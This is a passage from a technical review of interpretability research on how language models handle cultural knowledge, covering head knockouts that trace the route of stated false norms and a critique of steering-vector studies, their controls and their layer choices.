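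Blocking the top 16 heads in Llama changed the margin by 7.1, which is more than the 6.4 change from blocking all 128. Some of the remaining heads must therefore shift the margin in the opposite direction when they read the norm, or respond differently when the top 16 can't read it. Either way, the effects of single heads can't simply be added up.

### Did the model still have the knowledge?

A model that adopts a false norm may not have learned the true one. Arif and colleagues therefore split the scenarios by whether the model answered correctly when the prompt gave only the country. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the false norm.

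| | Llama: known | Llama: unknown | Gemma: known | Gemma: unknown | Qwen: known | Qwen: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.5 | 7.3 | 17.6 | 7.0 | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| Blocked in the middle band | 66.0 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| Blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 13.9 | 85.7 | 25.8 | – | – |
| Erased before the band | 84.7 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 30.5 | 93.4 | 22.9 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that the norm displaced the right answer, which remained available throughout. In one sense this has to be true, because a prompt can't change what the weights store. Blocking the norm in every layer also nearly recreates the prompt that gave only the country, and the known scenarios are by definition the ones the model answered correctly on that prompt. A high rate of recovery therefore mostly confirms that the knockout works cleanly.

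Blocking the false norm doesn't show whether the true norm was in the stream while the model was following the false one. The model may retrieve the Indonesian custom about presents and then override it, or it may use the stated norm without ever retrieving the custom. Blocking the stated norm would restore the right answer in both cases, because the model could retrieve the custom in the new run. Telling them apart would require reading the true norm from the states of the *unblocked* run, ideally with a probe tested on countries and customs it wasn't trained on.

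Arif and colleagues provide a little evidence of this kind. They found a direction that separates false from true norms only when the prompt names the country. It predicted resistance with an AUROC of .731 in Qwen but only .575 in Llama and Gemma. The direction seems to reflect some conflict between the norm and the country in all three models, but the signal is faint in Llama and Gemma. The result also doesn't show that the state contains the correct custom.

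The same erasure test can show what further training changes. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples in which the answer corrects a false norm, and resistance rose to between 85% and 92% on countries included in the training. Erasing the false norm after the first layer moved the margin by 12.7 in Llama, 20.0 in Gemma and 8.6 in Qwen before the training, and by 7.1, 7.2 and 4.7 afterwards. The models' answers still depended on the false norm, but less than before.

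### A route for statements in the prompt

These experiments trace the path from a sentence in the prompt to the answer. The sentence enters the stream at its own tokens, and attention heads in the middle layers carry its content to the columns where the model writes the answer. The knockouts don't show which weights hold the Indonesian custom, or at which layer the model would retrieve it if the prompt didn't state a norm, so cultural knowledge could be stored somewhere else.

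The route may not be specific to culture either. It carries both true and false norms, and it might also carry a false claim about chemistry or a user's instruction to write in verse. Running the same knockout on these other inputs would show whether the role of layers 12–15 in Llama is specific to culture.

The depth of the route is also known for only one kind of prompt, in which the norm was a plain English sentence placed after the country. Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the answers. When it attributed the same norm to a guide to local customs, resistance fell to 6.5% in Llama, 7.5% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. When the norm came before the country, resistance rose to 38.8%, 43.5% and 80.5%. Arif and colleagues didn't repeat the knockouts with these prompts, so the norm could be affecting the answer through the same layers, but more or less strongly, or through other layers.

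The study covers three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and takes all its norms from a single reference work, which treats each country as one culture. It reports knockout results only for Llama and Gemma, and of the three models, only Llama has a route narrow enough to trace to a few heads.

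## Steering: what adding a direction shows

Unlike patching, which replaces a state with one from another run, steering adds a fixed vector to the state, so researchers can reuse the vector on any prompt. If adding a "Turkey" vector makes a model answer as though the user lived in Turkey, the vector is clearly related to Turkey. Some studies also make the much stronger claim that the model encodes culture at the layer where the vector works best.

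### Building a vector from pairs of prompts

The standard method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as the same question with and without the sentence "I live in Turkey". For each pair, researchers record the states at one layer and one token, usually the last, and subtract one from the other. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference, and a number $\alpha$ sets how much of it they add:

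$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( x_i^{+} - x_i^{-} \right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v.$$

Whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels out, and averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any single question. (Khanuja and colleagues built their vectors from dictionary features, which is a variant of the same idea.)

Suppose the stream has two numbers. The first rises with anything Turkish, and the second rises when users have mentioned something about themselves.

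| | With "I live in Turkey" | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Question 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Mean | (3, 2.5) | (1, 0.5) | (2, 2) |

A new question without the sentence has the state $(1, 0)$, and the model answers "Istanbul" instead of "Chicago" if the first number is above 2. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the state becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the answer stays "Chicago". With $\alpha = 1$, it becomes $(3, 2)$ and the answer changes to "Istanbul". But the second number in this vector has nothing to do with Turkey. Adding it could make the model's answers more personal, and researchers who checked only the city names would miss that change.

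The most common control is a random vector of the same length, which tests whether any push of that size would change the answer. In this two-dimensional example, nearly 40% of random directions would also produce "Istanbul". In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random vector of this length would typically move the first number by only about 0.04, so it is a weak control in a real model. A vector built from "I live on the third floor" would be a stricter one. In the example it might be $(0, 2)$, which leaves the answer at "Chicago" and so shows that the personal half of the Turkey vector doesn't cause the change to "Istanbul".

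A strong vector can also change answers by damaging the model, so researchers need to check its fluency and its accuracy on unrelated tasks.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

To choose a layer, researchers usually add the vector at each layer in turn and keep the layer with the largest effect. They should do this with questions that are not in the final test.

The result of a layer search depends on how the study sets the steering strength. Some studies multiply the raw average difference by $\alpha$, some scale the vector to length 1 before multiplying, and others set the vector's length to a fixed share of the state's length. Because the state's norm grows across layers, a vector of length 1 is weaker relative to the state at a later layer. The same search could therefore select an early layer under one convention and a later layer under another.

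### Telling a model where the user lives

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on about 12,000 two-option questions covering Turkey, Russia, France, Bangladesh and the United States. One question asks whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. It compared English questions that began "I live in Turkey" with Turkish versions that didn't name the country.

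Stating the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The increase was 35 points in Gemma2-9b, 22 in the larger Gemma2-27b, and 68 for Bengali in Aya-8b. Starting the question with a single word such as "baklava" or "lira" produced most of the same increase. Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that the models contain local knowledge that the language of a question often does not bring out.

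That seems right for questions about customs, but the gap also measures how often a model guesses a user's country from their language. The right answer to "Which of these names is most likely mine?" depends on where the user lives. Without that information, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names.

To choose where to steer, they patched the last token's state in Gemma2-9b, which has 42 layers, from a prompt with options labelled A and B into one with options numbered 1 and 2. A patch that copied the finished answer would produce a letter. Between layers 23 and 30, the patched model tended to give the local answer as a number, so the state apparently carried something more general than the final token. But the options seem to have been in the same order in both prompts, so the state could have carried "the second option" instead of "the Turkish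 option". Reversing the order in one prompt would distinguish these two explanations.

They then built steering vectors and added them at one layer to the tokens Gemma2-9b generated. They tried layers 15 to 30 and strengths from −2 to 2. Steering helped from around layer 19 to layer 28. Negative strengths made the answers more American. The table shows the share of local answers; guessing would give .50.

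| Questions | Country not stated | Vector from name questions | Vector from all questions | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | .607 | .748 | .737 | .909 |
| Cities | .426 | .667 | .797 | 1.000 |
| Food, traditions and laws | .557 | .635 | .606 | .786 |
| CulturalBench | .752 | .769 | .769 | .860 |

The vector from name questions also helped with other tasks, and Veselovsky and colleagues describe localisation as independent of the task. However, the vector closed 42% of the gap for cities and only 16% for CulturalBench. Questions about names and cities mostly require the model to select a country. The vector seems to supply the country, but it helps less with questions that require knowledge of how people live there.

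Vectors also transferred between languages. For Russia, a vector from English prompts raised the share of local answers from .551 to .776, more than one from Russian prompts did (.744). For Bangladesh, the English vector raised the share only from .621 to .656, while the Bengali one raised it to .777.

In four of five languages, GPT-4o judged the steered open-ended texts more faithful to the culture than texts from prompts that named the country. It also judged them less stereotyped in four of five. But some of the published examples don't match the country. Asked in English for a traditional dance, the model described the dabke, from the Levant, when steered towards Turkey, and Bharatanatyam, from southern India, when steered towards Bangladesh. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the vectors point towards a region at least as much as a country. The study doesn't report a comparison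 with random vectors.

### A vector for every culture

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked for a universal vector that would make a model answer for whichever culture goes with the language of the prompt. They averaged the vectors of four countries and tested the result on the fifth. On the two-option questions, the universal vector raised the average score for the four countries other than the United States from .58 to .67. Each country's own vector raised it to .72, and stating the country raised it to .89.

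One option was always American, so the universal vector might encode only "not the American answer". Another version of the test addresses this by offering one option from each of the five cultures, so guessing would score .20.

| Country | Country not stated | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | .418 | .537 | .719 | .863 |
| France | .233 | .292 | .308 | .860 |
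| Russia | .286 | .565 | .542 | .914 |
| Turkey | .285 | .441 | .526 | .841 |
| United States | .219 | .371 | .596 | .848 |

Adding more answer options doesn't completely rule out the simpler explanation that the vector only removes American answers. If half the answers for Russia were originally American, and the vector removed them and left the other answers in the same proportions, the Russian share would double from .286 to .57. The American row is better evidence, because adding a universal vector built from the four other countries raised the share of American answers, whereas a "not American" vector should have lowered it.

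In the two-option test, however, the best American result came from *subtracting* the universal vector, as one would expect if it meant "not American". The evidence for a universal vector is therefore mixed, and Veselovsky and colleagues call it preliminary.

### Moving models on a map of values

The Inglehart–Welzel map places countries on two axes derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three small models across this map.

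The researchers used 600 dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The probabilities that a model gives to options A and B determine its position on the map. They built the vectors from half the dilemmas by subtracting the state for a situation paired with one option from the state for the same situation paired with the opposite option. None of these texts named a country.

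They also gave some of the test dilemmas to 65 people in Vietnam and compared their choices with their survey answers. Answers to six of the ten survey questions were significantly related to the choices. One of the six, about trust, correlated negatively (−.30), which suggests that the trust dilemmas measure something different from the survey question.

Dang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ to search for layers and kept the four most effective in each model: layers 16–19 of 36 in Qwen, 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama, and 12–15 of 34 in Gemma. They added a vector at all four layers, so a strength of 0.5 adds up to about two full vectors by the last of the four, similar to the strength of 2 at one layer in Gemma2-9b.

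The effect of steering levelled off only at strengths of about .5 to .6, the top of the range tested. Dang and colleagues interpret this as the limit of what one direction can do, but normalisation would make the effect level off for any direction. If a vector is at right angles to the state and equally long, adding it turns the state by 45 degrees. Doubling the vector increases the turn to 63 degrees, and doubling it again increases it only to 76.

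To move the model toward a particular country's position on the map, they combined steering with a prompt that described a typical citizen's survey answers. The table shows how far the model was from the country's real position.

| Country | Qwen: default | Prompt | Prompt and vector | Gemma: default | Prompt | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
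| India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Mexico | 3.81 | 3.48 | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.02 | 1.60 |
| Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 |

Qwen came very close to all four countries, while Gemma ended up farther from Denmark and Vietnam than with the prompt alone. Llama moved much less, for example from 1.80 to 1.14 for Vietnam.

Qwen's results show that steering can change answers to value questions a great deal, but not that the vectors contain anything about Vietnam. The researchers used the same vectors for every country and chose the strength that brought the model closest to each country's position on a separate set of dilemmas. Vectors that produce only a general shift in values could give the same result if their strength were chosen this way.

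### When one axis moves the other

Ideally, a vector for one axis would leave the other unchanged. Dang and colleagues measured how far this was from true with an entanglement ratio:

$$E = \frac{|\text{shift along the other axis}|}{|\text{shift along the intended axis}|}.$$

With vectors alone, the ratio was .72 in Llama, .77 in Gemma and .81 in Qwen. In Gemma, a shift of 1 towards self-expression would therefore typically come with a shift of .77 on the traditional–secular axis. Adding the country prompt lowered the ratios to .53, .73 and .74.

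The two axes are also correlated across real countries, at .474, and the paper suggests that the models mirror this correlation. The comparison is loose because the ratio uses absolute values, so it would be just as high if the second axis moved in the opposite direction to the human pattern. The ratio is also unstable when the intended shift is small. At a strength of .2, the self-expression vector moved Qwen by +.15 in workplace dilemmas and −.22 in legal ones, which left an overall shift close to zero. Because its effect reversed between the two settings, the vector isn't a clean value axis.

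Country vectors may have similar limits. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) compares its method with country vectors in Phi-4 and suggests that one fixed direction is a poor match for a cultural target with six attributes.

Steering with vectors alone also made the models less accurate on general knowledge. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual exam benchmark, accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.1% in Llama, from 73.4% to 70.7% in Qwen and from 60.8% to 56.4% in Gemma. Perplexity stayed close to normal at a strength of 0.2 but rose at higher strengths. Dang and colleagues don't report a random-vector control, so it's unclear how much of the movement on the map a random vector of the same strength would also cause.

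### Language vectors in a cultural quiz

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) did run that control in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*. They entered a competition on everyday cultural knowledge, based on BLEnD, using vectors for languages instead of cultures. Each vector is the average state over 1,000 sentences in one language minus the average over the other languages, scaled to length 1. They reasoned that if language and culture overlap inside a model, pushing it towards Amharic might help it answer questions about Ethiopia.

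Qwen2.5-72B, entered with a vector added at layer 26, answered 86.96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and came seventh of 17. In later tests, the average gain from steering across all countries and languages was below half a percentage point in every configuration. Accuracy rose by up to 1.5 points for some combinations of country and language and fell for others.

The vectors also matched the cultures only roughly. Ecuador, Mexico and Spain shared one Spanish vector. Questions in Arabic about Algeria used a vector for Kabyle, a Berber language, and questions in Chinese about Singapore used one for Malay.

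As a control, Al Ghussin and colleagues averaged the effects of four random vectors of the same length. These averages stayed near zero, while the effects of the language vectors varied more and included some clear losses. Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that the language vectors do something random vectors don't, but don't reliably help. The first claim needs a fairer comparison, because averaging four independent effects halves their spread. A single language vector would look more variable than the random average even if it were no different from a random vector. Comparing each language vector with individual random vectors would solve this.

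### Is culture encoded where steering works best?

Dang and colleagues infer from their layer search that cultural information is concentrated in a few layers, and write that steering identifies where the model encodes it. For a small $\alpha$, the effect of steering at layer $l$ on a score $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\, g^{(l)} \cdot v^{(l)},$$

where $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the state. The gradient measures how strongly the rest of the network responds to a change at that point. A layer can therefore do well in the search because its vector is long or because later layers are sensitive to it. In this invented example, a sublayer in layer 5 wrote the feature, and later layers added to it:

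| Layer | Length of the vector | Response per unit of length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Steering works best at layer 20, even though the feature entered the stream much earlier and a probe could detect it at all three layers.

Every later layer can transform or cancel a vector added early. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a single layer where probes worked well, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Probes at later layers showed that the effect had faded within a few layers. When the paper steered over a range of layers, the effect reached the output.

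A vector added at a late layer has few layers left to act through. Wang, Dang and colleagues (*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, 2026) tested this with emotion vectors in three models that handle text, sound and images. They scaled each vector to a fixed fraction of the state's length so that layers could be compared. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
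|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, adding a joy vector at the last layer, where the probe worked best, raised the joy score of the model's text by .02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding the joy vector at layer 18 raised the score by .15, with a 95% interval that just included zero, and adding it at four layers together raised the score by .55. The paper's headline 26-fold difference compares those four layers with the last layer alone. The difference between layer 18 and the last layer is about sevenfold.

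Wang and colleagues propose that steering works best where a feature is already readable and enough layers remain to act on it. With two thresholds fitted to each model, their rule predicted the best layer almost exactly in Qwen and Phi-4, but in MiniCPM it predicted layer 10 when the best was layer 19. MiniCPM is weak evidence for or against the proposal, because steering it towards joy at four layers had no reliable effect. The best layer for probing is also an unreliable reference point. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that beyond three eighths of the network's depth, a concept's probe scores varied by at most .04 AUROC between layers.

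Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the best layer for steering depends on the wording of the prompt, which suggests that it doesn't show where a model encodes culture. On the same multiple-choice questions, the best layer in Qwen2.5-7B was 25 when the prompt named the region and 8 when it didn't. In Qwen3-32B, the best layers were 23 and 55. In Qwen2.5-72B, they were 2 and 3, far from the layer 26 chosen during development. Steering had almost no effect at many layers, so chance probably determined some of these results. Using vectors of length 1 also favours early layers.

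### Steering the meaning or the letter

A vector can also succeed by triggering a response that has little to do with the feature it is named after. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with NormBank, a collection of situations in which an action is taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then changed the letters without changing the vectors.

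With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the other by 4.63 more than random vectors of equal length did. When the options were changed so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the vectors still pushed toward the old letters, by 3.00, while their effect on the intended meaning was slightly negative, at −0.33. Testing only the original letters would therefore have wrongly suggested that the vectors gave excellent control of social norms.

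The problem also depended on depth. With vectors of equal length, meaning had a slightly larger effect than the letter halfway through the network, but the letter had the larger effect at the three later depths tested. A layer search that uses multiple-choice answers could therefore choose a late layer because the vector controls letters there. The letter effect fell by 98% when the researchers built the vectors from states at the end of the situation, before the options appeared.

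The result didn't hold on Social Chemistry, another collection of moral judgements, where the vectors followed meaning. But Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers in that test and at later layers for NormBank, so depth could explain part of the difference. The scenario study largely avoids the problem of vectors following option letters instead of meaning, because Dang and colleagues built their vectors from the text of the options and randomised the letters.

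### What a successful vector establishes

If a vector changes answers to new questions more than suitable controls do, adding that direction at that layer and those tokens is sufficient to shift the output, which a probe can't establish. A vector can also change the output when the logit lens can't recover the answer from the states, as in the cases that *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines.

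Even when adding a direction is enough to change the model's answers, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction in the same way. The steering strengths in the study of Gemma2-9b suggest that it may not. At $\alpha = 1$, a vector moves the state exactly as far as the sentence "I live in Turkey" does on average. But for most countries the best strength was 2, the highest tested, and scores were still well below those with the sentence. The sentence probably also works through the columns of other tokens, which later attention heads can read, and through details of each question that averaging removes.

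Researchers could test this by removing the direction from the states when the prompt does say "I live in Turkey". If the model then stopped choosing Istanbul, that would show it needs the direction to give its normal answer. If it still chose Istanbul, the direction would be one way to produce that answer, but not the only one.
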